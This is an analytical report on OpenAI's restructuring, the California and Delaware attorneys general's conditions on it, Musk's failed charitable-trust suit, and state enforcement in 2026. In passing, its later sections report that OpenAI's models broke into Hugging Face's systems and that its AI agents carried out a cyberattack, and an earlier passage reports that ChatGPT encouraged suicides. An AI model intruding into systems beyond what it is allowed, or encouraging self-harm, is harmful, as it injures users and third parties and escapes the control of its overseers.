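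That claim was already open to challenge. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had argued in an April 2025 petition to Bonta, published by the San Francisco Foundation, that California could protect OpenAI's charitable assets because OpenAI had built them up there and had little contact with Delaware. In their reply, OpenAI's lawyers said they would leave some questions alone for now, given the "productive cooperation" between the two sides. These included the scope of Bonta's authority and the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that the law of the state of incorporation governs how a corporation runs itself. The lawyers were politely reminding Bonta that OpenAI might contest his jurisdiction if he sued.

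The states made it clear that they might go to court. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this. Altman's remark about being sued suggests that a lawsuit was a real possibility in mid-October. Jennings's best-known warning, that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", appeared in the Financial Times two days after the closing, so it is better evidence of how she meant to supervise the deal than of what she threatened beforehand. Neither state sued over the restructuring. A lawsuit would probably have delayed the investors' money even if OpenAI won, and the prospect of that delay may have been the states' strongest leverage.

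The public opposition is well documented, but its influence is hard to measure. Besides the petition and the open letters, OpenAI faced pressure from a competitor, Meta. CalMatters (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion, warning that the precedent could have "seismic implications for Silicon Valley". OpenAI's lawyers responded to the petition by accusing the company's most powerful detractors of spreading a false narrative for commercial gain. They also rejected the comparison with health insurers, arguing that the nonprofit was not converting and that the statutes behind those cases covered only health facilities.

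OpenAI was more conciliatory toward the nonprofits themselves. It had already announced a commission to advise on its charitable work, and it named the members six days after the petition. One member was Robert Ross, former chief executive of The California Endowment. The convener, Daniel Zingale, had been a senior vice president there. The Endowment exists because of the Blue Cross settlement, the precedent the petitioners wanted Bonta to follow.

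Some of what the campaigners asked for in May appeared in the October terms, including a duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions and protections against diluting the nonprofit's powers. OpenAI's reversal in May, which kept the nonprofit in charge, may have been a concession to the states, but the company also had its own reasons for it. In February 2025, when Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights that could fend off a hostile takeover. Keeping the nonprofit in control also helped OpenAI argue about price. Its lawyers told Bonta that, because control wasn't changing, Musk's bid was irrelevant and the nonprofit's assets didn't need to be valued as if control were being sold.

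### A promise bought out or an exit blocked

Many critics think OpenAI bought its way out of a founding promise. Obsolete concluded that it had always been hard to imagine OpenAI and its investors not getting their way. Orson Aguilar, a member of the Eyes On OpenAI coalition, told CalMatters (republished by LAist) that nothing in the deal had meaningfully changed the company's influence over the nonprofit. Others own 74% of the stock, but those shares do not appoint any directors, so Fortune's (2026) description of the Foundation as having ceded "74% control" can mislead.

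The attorneys general emphasized what they had prevented. Bonta said he had secured concessions to "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose", according to Claims Journal (2026). Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected, partly because the states can still enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission. The Not For Private Gain campaigners called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal in November 2025, but in September 2026 they called the restructuring "a major loss for the public". Both judgments can be right, since the campaigners compared the deal first with the December plan and then with the structure OpenAI already had.

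The buyout reading fits the profit caps and the reservation of AGI. OpenAI removed both completely, and no term in California's agreement preserves either. The caps were the most concrete form of the founding promise because they specified where the money would go if OpenAI became enormously valuable. A 26% stake and a warrant are a large payment for giving up the caps, but they still replace that promise.

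OpenAI was also unable to escape state oversight and the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, both of which it had planned to give up. It also had to accept a rule unlike anything it had proposed, which requires directors to consider only the mission, not profit, when they decide whether a model is safe. Of the three, the safety rule looks most like a true concession, because it is hard to see what OpenAI gained from it. The nonprofit's appointment power, by contrast, also protects incumbent directors from investors, especially while nearly the same people sit on both boards.

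The mission's wording was easier to change than its legal force. Fortune found that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax returns six times in nine filings, eventually dropping all references to safety. The old operating agreement referred to "safe" AGI, while the nonprofit's certificate, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, refers only to AGI that benefits all of humanity. California's agreement sets the nonprofit's mission at the time of the recapitalization to the certificate's version and requires the company to have an identical mission.

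The investors' later behavior suggests that the full exit was unnecessary. SoftBank approved its funding even though the nonprofit still appointed the board. In June 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, the company filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). Investors had wanted ordinary stock without a cap, and once they had it, they were willing to leave formal control with a charity. OpenAI's case for the December plan therefore looks overstated, at least on control. This also gives other nonprofits a reason to resist investors who say that a company cannot raise capital while a charity controls it.

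A stock market listing will test the parts of OpenAI's old structure that survived. In September 2026 the campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would continue after a listing. California's agreement requires OpenAI to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to weakening the Class N shares, but this requirement does not oblige OpenAI to preserve their powers.

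## What Musk's failed lawsuit decided about private enforcement

While the attorneys general were negotiating with OpenAI, Elon Musk was suing it over much the same issue. Musk, who had co-founded the charity and given it about $38 million, claimed that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust by moving the charity's work into a business. Before trial, the court ruled that a donor like Musk could sue. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The court never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

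### Who can sue besides the state

California has let some private people enforce a charity's purpose since 1964. In the osteopathic college case, Justice Traynor saw no reason to stop dissenting trustees from supplementing the attorney general's power. He wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but he was mainly worried about lawsuits by the general public, whereas trustees are few and are responsible for running the charity. He also remarked, though he did not need to decide the point, that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable purposes have an interest in those purposes.

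Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code now lists who may sue over a breach of a charitable trust. The list includes the attorney general, the charity's directors, officers and members, and anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. Musk could have sued as a director until he left OpenAI's board in February 2018. After that, he needed an interest in the assets, which only his donations could plausibly have given him.

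A donation can create a charitable trust even if nobody calls it one. The donor must intend to create a trust and hand over property for a charitable purpose. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift to a university for medical research does.

That is consistent with the *Queen of Angels* rule that a charity holds all its assets in trust for its purposes, whoever gave them. An attorney general can enforce that rule without proving what any donor intended, but a donor who sues on the basis of a gift has to show that the gift itself came with a specific purpose.

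In a 2005 California case, a donor had attached unusually clear terms to its gift. A foundation had paid for a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to support basic research. If UCLA did not meet the conditions, the money would go to another medical school. The foundation sued after UCLA failed to appoint anyone qualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could enforce the trust, but the appeals court let the foundation's case go ahead.

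### The rulings before trial

Musk first sued in state court in February 2024 but dropped the case in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024 and eventually made 26 claims. In a motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) listed 13 that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed, including self-dealing and racketeering. In October 2025, Musk gave up his claim of an implied contract to argue unjust enrichment instead, which means that someone has unfairly kept a benefit at another person's expense.

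When the judge refused to block the restructuring in March 2025, she wrote that whether Musk's gifts had created a trust was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She offered him a quick trial that fall on the central claim because an unlawful conversion could do serious harm. The trial did not begin until April 2026, six months after the recapitalization had closed, so if Musk had won, the court would have had to undo a finished transaction.

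OpenAI argued on several grounds that Musk had no standing. The judge rejected these arguments on 15 January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). The 1959 Restatement did not let donors enforce charitable trusts, but the newer edition does, and OpenAI argued that California had never adopted this change. The judge replied that California courts routinely rely on the newer edition, and that Musk had a special interest in the trust anyway.

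OpenAI also argued that Musk's legal interest had ended because his money reached it indirectly. Musk gave first through YC.org, a charity that took donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction, but the fund's sponsor owns the money and the donor can only advise on where it goes. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument because Musk had used his right to advise and the sponsors had followed his advice. She added that the rule OpenAI proposed would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

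Her ruling on another OpenAI argument also matters to the states. OpenAI claimed that section 5142 did not apply to it because it was a Delaware corporation, the internal affairs argument that its lawyers had set aside in their letter to Bonta. She found, much as the April 2025 petition had argued, that California law could apply because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in the state and did most of its work there. If the ruling had come a year earlier, it might have strengthened Bonta's position in the negotiations.

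The judge left it to the trial to settle whether Musk's gifts had a specific purpose. Musk testified that he had set two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that its tax filings and audited accounts showed no restricted donations. The judge thought a condition could count even if it matched what the charity already planned to do, but the evidence that Musk had set any conditions was in dispute.

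The standing ruling is probably the most useful part of the case for other donors, but they should not rely on it too heavily. A federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind the state's courts, and OpenAI could contest it if the case is appealed.

### The trial and the verdict

Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes the three claims that reached the jury. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation of breaching a charitable trust. He accused the same three defendants and OpenAI Group PBC of unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He wanted Altman removed from the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. His expert estimated that $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from his donations.

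The trial began on 27 April, and more than 20 witnesses testified live over 11 days, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk's evidence that he had set conditions came mostly from messages with Altman. In 2015, when Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The messages show that Musk cared about the structure, but they are much vaguer than the UCLA donor's terms.

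Brockman's private notes were more damaging to OpenAI. In September 2017 Musk had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and they assured him they supported the nonprofit. In November Brockman wrote that if they became a business three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert without him. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the outcome to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial.

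OpenAI denied that anyone had promised Musk it would stay a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers argued that his gifts were too general to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent the money years before he sued. They also denied that anyone had emptied the charity, whose stake was worth roughly $200 billion. OpenAI had earlier called the Foundation "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

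The size of that stake is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI took the charity's money, but a weaker one to Musk's complaint that OpenAI had abandoned the nonprofit, open-source project he meant to fund.

OpenAI also attacked Musk's motives. Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and according to his co-founders he had demanded control. He sued only after starting a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. The judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field. A plaintiff's motives do not settle whether a trust was breached, but they could have helped OpenAI argue that Musk's own conduct should bar his claims. They also point to a wider problem with private enforcement, because few people can afford such a case and those who can may well have a business interest in it.

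Each side accused the other of neglecting AI safety, but the judge kept most of that argument out of the trial. She said the case was about a charitable trust, not about whether AI would damage humanity.

The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that the time limits barred both the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim. Following the instructions on the verdict form, they skipped every other question, including whether a trust had existed, whether OpenAI had breached it and what part Microsoft had played. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict as the court's own, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

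Musk called the result "a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it "a substantive" decision in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Savitt was partly right, because the jury had to judge when Musk knew enough to sue and evidently did not accept his account. But he overstated the verdict when he said the jurors had found that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. That issue came up only indirectly on the verdict form, in questions they never reached.

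### When the clock started

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Under California's discovery rule, the time runs from when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so his trust claim was too late if he had reason to know of the alleged breach before 5 August 2021. The cutoff for unjust enrichment was 5 August 2022.

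| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk demands a commitment to the nonprofit; he later testified that he suspected in 2017 that he was being "swindled" |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary; Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
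| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and comments publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| 5 August 2021 | Cutoff for the trust claim |
| 5 August 2022 | Cutoff for the unjust enrichment claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion; Musk dates his discovery to around this deal |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

The jurors had to decide only whether the claims were late, without choosing a starting date. A FindLaw article on the verdict reports that they thought Musk knew before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. Their answers on the verdict form were less specific than that, and OpenAI's parent was still a nonprofit.

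Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him too little for him to see how far it had gone. He had some evidence. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him that investors in the subsidiary "should never expect a profit". But according to OpenAI's testimony, the profit cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after that. OpenAI also moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the for-profit entity, and the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk. She therefore left the question of timing to the jury. Musk's public comment in September 2020 is hard to reconcile with the claim that he discovered the change more than two years later.

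Under the verdict, a donor who sees a mission eroding gradually has to sue while the harm is still partly a prediction, and may lose for that reason. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the business and would receive everything above the caps. By 2023 he had a better case on the merits, but the jury thought he had waited too long after learning enough to sue.

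It is also unclear whether a later change starts a new limitations period. The recapitalization closed more than a year after Musk sued, and another donor with a restricted gift might argue that it was a separate breach. OpenAI would presumably answer that it was the last step in a process that had been public since 2019. Neither attorney general was a party to the case, so the jury's finding about what Musk knew does not prevent either from suing.

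### The appeal and the antitrust claims

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to avoid "a precedent to loot charities". A week later, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal. There was no public sign of a ruling by early December 2026.

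Musk's chances on appeal look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested as much when she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) expect the appeal to depend on a narrow question, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that question, he would still have to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI had breached it.

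The judge had reserved a second phase of the California case for Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft and for OpenAI's counterclaims against him. In July 2026 Musk won an order that could allow the court to consider the antitrust claims, but the judge was skeptical of them, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026).

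Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas, accusing it of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026. The claims against OpenAI go to a jury in March 2027, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A win in either case could cost OpenAI money or limit its partnerships, but antitrust law protects competition rather than a charity's purpose.

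### What donors, founders and staff could do differently

A donor who wants to be able to enforce a gift's conditions should put them in a signed agreement before paying. The UCLA donor's contract is a good model because it set out what the money was for and who would get it if the university failed to comply. For an AI charity, the agreement could say whether the charity may move its staff and technology into a company. Donor-advised funds make this harder because, as OpenAI noted in its motion, sponsors tell donors that they cannot attach material restrictions. Such a donor might do better to give directly, even though giving indirectly did not deprive Musk of standing.

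The agreement could also require the charity to report any major transfer of assets, so that a donor would know when the time limit for suing had probably started to run. According to OpenAI, Musk had until about March 2022 to challenge the subsidiary. A donor who would rather negotiate than sue can ask the charity to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while they talk.

Founders give up their clearest right to sue when they leave the board. An outvoted director can still sue, as the osteopathic trustees did, and does not have to show that a donation created a trust. Founders who plan to leave can try to keep an independent director on the board, or name an outside enforcer in a contract.

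Section 5142 does not list ordinary employees among those who can sue, but they may notice a change of purpose long before donors do. In March 2018, soon after Musk left the board, Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. The public learned of that email and Brockman's notes through the lawsuit. Staff with similar evidence can take it to the attorney general, who can sue without being a donor or director.

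## The conditions the attorneys general set and how they can enforce them

Attorneys general can sue over a charity's purpose without being donors, so Bonta and Jennings, unlike Musk, did not have to prove standing as donors. In October 2025 they also obtained written promises from OpenAI. Some of these are much easier to enforce than a general duty to benefit humanity, because a judge can verify them by checking dates or a list of directors. Another state could copy most of the text, but few of the terms would work on a company that no charity controls.

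### Two documents with nearly the same terms

California's document is a contract, which a lawyer from Bonta's office and a lawyer for OpenAI signed. Delaware's is a statement of no objection to the recapitalization, which Jennings issued on condition that OpenAI make a list of commitments. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the two documents and matched up their paragraphs.

| Term | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph |
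|---|---|---|
| Headquarters stay in California | 1 | None |
| Nonprofit appoints the company's directors | 2 | 1 |
| Nonprofit's directors must further the mission | 5 | 4 |
| Nonprofit holds charitable assets in California | 6 | None |
| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | 8 | 6 |
| Safety and Security Committee approves safety actions and can halt a release | 9, 11 | 7, 9 |
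| Committee's chair stays off the company's board | 10 | 8 |
| Second director serves only the nonprofit within a year | 14 | 12 |
| Annual public report | 17 | 15 |
| Regular meetings with the state | 18 | 16 |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 |
| State can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense | 20 | 18 |

The terms that appear only in California's version concern OpenAI's presence in the state. They include a duty to give notice before either headquarters moves elsewhere. Delaware had less need for such terms because its authority comes from OpenAI's incorporation there.

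The difference in form could matter more in a lawsuit. California's contract ends only if both sides agree in writing, and both accept that the San Francisco Superior Court will hear any dispute under it. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) left open whether his office had authority over a Delaware nonprofit, so this clause spares California an argument it might have lost. But OpenAI could still contest his authority if the state sued on other grounds.

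According to Obsolete, both states made their non-objection depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court. If OpenAI broke a term, Bonta could sue for breach of contract. Jennings might instead have to argue that her condition had not been met, or that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped lead the campaign against the original plan, sees less of a difference, arguing in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025) that either state could sue OpenAI for violating that state's document.

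The nonprofit is the only party on OpenAI's side of the contract with California. OpenAI Group PBC is not a party, so the provision that the company will publish annual reports is the nonprofit's promise about its subsidiary. A state that reuses the text should probably have the company sign it too.

### The power to stop a release

The company's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. This rule relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate change how a board manages a company. The company would need the nonprofit's approval to repeal the rule, and repeal would also contradict California's agreement. However, repeal does not clearly fall under any of the changes that require 21 days' notice, so a careful drafter would add it to that list.

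California's agreement does not define "safety and security", but the rule covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, so an issue probably counts once the committee takes it up. Whitmer's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that if the committee can decide what the words mean, it could put almost any constraint on releases.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it what the California Attorney General calls "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can also order the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It can therefore be stricter than the company's policy, but it isn't required to be. The text mentions halting only releases, so it is less clear whether the committee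 could stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company.

When the deal closed, the committee consisted of four part-time directors: the computer scientist Zico Kolter, its chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can observe all its meetings and receives the same information as its members. He later testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally asked for two releases to be delayed.

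Four part-time directors will struggle to check the work of a company with thousands of employees, so the agreement requires the company to provide the nonprofit with staff, research and access to its models, free of charge, whenever the nonprofit reasonably needs them for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But the agreement doesn't require anyone to request this help, so it is weaker than *OpenAI Report Card* suggests. That critical assessment, published a year after the deal, reads it as requiring the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

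### What the states get to see

The company's senior executives must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must work out an agenda with the office beforehand and provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.

The nonprofit must also give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a headquarters move out of California. The 21 days do not start until the notice includes all the material facts. Like California's ordinary notice rule for asset sales, this requirement does not give the state a veto.

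The attorney general can hire experts to review one of these changes and bill the nonprofit for reasonable costs. The company that wants the change does not pay directly. The clause does not cover experts on whether a model is safe to release, so the state would have to pay for those itself.

The public sees much less information. The company must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission, but the agreement does not specify what the report should contain.

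### A risky release from start to finish

Suppose tests in March show a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's safety staff want two more months to work on safeguards. A competitor is about to launch a similar model, and the committee lets the release go ahead on 1 April because OpenAI would lose too many customers by waiting.

The committee, some of the staff and probably the company's board would know about this decision, but no clause requires any of them to tell a state. The nonprofit must warn California about changes to the committee's authority, but a decision not to use that authority doesn't count as a change. A model release is also not among the changes that require 21 days' notice.

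A state's first scheduled chance to learn about the decision would be the next quarterly meeting, which could be almost three months away. Executives of the company that wanted the release would attend that meeting, and they might not mention it. The nonprofit directors who meet the state twice a year come from a different committee. The state would therefore be more likely to learn about the decision from an employee, a journalist or an accident.

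A state that suspects a problem can demand documents. California and Delaware both did so in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Duball reports on California's subpoena in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and Baker (2026) reports on Delaware's in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. State investigators do not need the agreements to demand documents, but they can learn from them which ones to ask for.

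The clause that OpenAI would have broken is hard to identify. The company would still have complied with paragraph 11, which guarantees the committee's authority to halt a release, and with paragraph 8, which describes what the company's certificate contains. California's best argument would probably rest on paragraph 5, which says the nonprofit's directors "shall" act to further the mission and with loyalty and care. The committee's members are directors of the nonprofit, so they would have broken that promise if they put sales before safety.

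They would also have breached their duties under Delaware's charity law, which Jennings could enforce without relying on her statement. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could, in principle, intervene in this situation, or if the nonprofit failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission.

Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to declare that the nonprofit had broken the agreement and to order it to comply. The order might require the committee to reconsider the release without regard to profit. A judge would probably be more reluctant to rule that the model itself was too dangerous. If the risk was urgent, either state could seek an injunction suspending the release during the case. In a charity case, a state can also ask a court to remove disloyal directors.

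The hardest part would be proving why the committee acted as it did. Directors seldom write down that they chose sales over safety, and courts generally defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith. The committee could also argue that the release served the mission, because sales pay for research or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. To win, the state would need emails or testimony showing that the mission was not the real reason.

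Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the attorneys general would require contemporaneous records of how the committee reached its important safety decisions, but the agreement with California does not require them. Such a requirement would be one of the most useful additions to any agreement modeled on this one, along with a duty to tell the state whenever the committee overrules the company's safety staff.

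Stockholders could also try to enforce the mission-only rule, because it is in the company's certificate. Whitmer thought that a suit by holders of at least 2% of the shares, arguing that directors had put profit ahead of safety, was now more likely to succeed in Delaware. At the $852 billion valuation of 2026, 2% of the company would cost about $17 billion, and investors with that much stock in a company do not usually bring suits that would reduce its profits. If OpenAI were listed on a stock market, $2 million of stock would be enough to bring a suit over a PBC's balancing duty, so many more stockholders could challenge its safety decisions.

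### Weak points and the offices' answers

Bonta and Jennings defended the terms mostly in general language, so more specific answers to critics have to come from the terms themselves. Bonta's office, the California Department of Justice, claimed in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings emphasized that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security".

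Much of the committee's authority depends on documents that OpenAI has not published. These include a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which sets out the committee's powers, and the contract that gives it the right to approve the company's actions. The agreement with the nonprofit about staff and resources is also private. OpenAI must, however, promptly send California the committee's contract and any material amendment, and must warn the state before materially changing the committee's authority. These requirements are a reasonable substitute for publication as far as state enforcement goes, but they do not help stockholders who might sue, or officials elsewhere who want to copy the arrangement and would have to write its most important contract themselves.

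The overlapping boards drew the most criticism. Kolter was the only member of the original committee who did not also sit on the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", according to CalMatters, and Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the committee to be truly independent. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". That aim is sensible for an ordinary company and its subsidiary, but this parent is supposed to restrain its subsidiary, and some disagreement between the boards would be a sign that it was doing so.

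The states required a separate chair, a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and annual training for everyone on both boards, covering the directors' duty to put the mission ahead of private interests. The company's own chief compliance officer, a slightly odd choice for this subject, provides the training together with outside lawyers.

The clause about the second director shows how much a condition's effect depends on its wording. California's text refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, and OpenAI said at the time that one would "transition" off the company's board. Instead, in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a new director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that this met the requirement. Christiano may well be a better choice for the committee than any existing director, but his appointment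 took nobody off the company's board, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. A state that wanted less overlap could set a maximum number of shared directors.

The agreement also requires most of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, which anyone can check. The company's board decides whether a director has some other relationship that could compromise their judgment. Obsolete looked at the eight people expected to join that board in October 2025. Altman was an employee, and three others ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to gain from its success. If those three did not count as independent, only four of the eight would have, one short of a majority.

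The states rely here on a ban on employees and managers and a requirement that only independent directors sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees. But the board itself decides who is independent enough for those committees. The attorneys general could still challenge a decision that looked absurd, though their position would be stronger if the agreement had given them the final say or listed the relationships that disqualify a director.

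California's agreement has no scale of penalties, while the state's AI safety law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own safety framework. A fixed penalty lets a regulator respond to a small breach without a major lawsuit, though a fine of that size would hardly affect OpenAI. If the annual report came out three months late, Bonta would have few options between writing a letter and going to court.

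The attorneys general say they are willing to sue, as Jennings made clear two days after the closing. California also kept a more drastic option, which is to try to reopen the deal, as its regulators did with Blue Cross. Its agreement not to object to the recapitalization was based on OpenAI having given it accurate information and left out no material facts. If that turned out to be false, the state could argue that its promise no longer held. But investors put another $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, and a judge would be very reluctant to unwind a company of that size. The threat is probably useful mainly for making OpenAI answer questions honestly.

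### What another state would need

A state can use these terms only where a charity controls the developer. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's directors, who choose the company's board and can stop a release, so the states have some influence over the company. Whitmer described the states' power over the business as "hinged to the nonprofit aspect of the organisation". If the charity were only a minority stockholder, as OpenAI proposed in December 2024, a state could not use charity law to question a decision about a model. A developer not controlled by a charity would have no reason to accept such terms unless another law gave the state power over it.

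The nonprofit's board can also end charitable control by giving up the Class N shares. That would presumably count as a change of control, so Bonta's office would have 21 days to sue. A stronger condition would require the charity to get the state's consent or a court's approval first.

OpenAI accepted the conditions because it wanted to close a deal that the states could have delayed. An attorney general who approached a charity-controlled developer with no deal pending would have the same legal duties to enforce, but much less bargaining power. The best time for a state to ask for committee records, a say over independence or a schedule of fines is before it agrees not to object to a deal.

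Finally, enforcement depends on the attorney general's willingness to act. OpenAI cannot end California's contract without the state's consent, but a later attorney general could agree to end it or choose not to enforce it. The contract applies only to the nonprofit and the attorney general, so members of the public probably could not sue under it.

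## How the attorneys general used their powers in the first year

On 16 November 2026, a little over a year after the recapitalization closed, Bonta sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out in July. But the two laws cited on the front page of his complaint protect consumers and the general public, and he could have used them against a developer with no ties to a charity. Most of the other states that acted against OpenAI that year also relied on consumer law.

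### Consumer cases and the planned listing

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The defendants are Altman and five OpenAI entities, including the OpenAI Foundation, which the Florida Attorney General identifies as a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco. Florida could sue the charity under consumer law without having any role in supervising it.

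Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI together. New York served a subpoena the next day. It demanded, among other things, records on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, health data, and the treatment of minors and older people (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Only the request for internal company policies seems broad enough to cover the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI said it would respond constructively and already had measures to protect its customers (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

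The news came days after OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about serious legal risks, so an investigation probably puts more pressure on it then than at most other times. The timing may have been a coincidence, but it gave the states some of the leverage that the investors' deadline had given Bonta and Jennings in 2025.

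Ten attorneys general tried to use the listing more directly. They wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates what companies tell investors, asking it to examine Altman's business dealings, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Much of the evidence about these dealings came out through Musk's lawsuit, so the case was useful to officials even though Musk lost.

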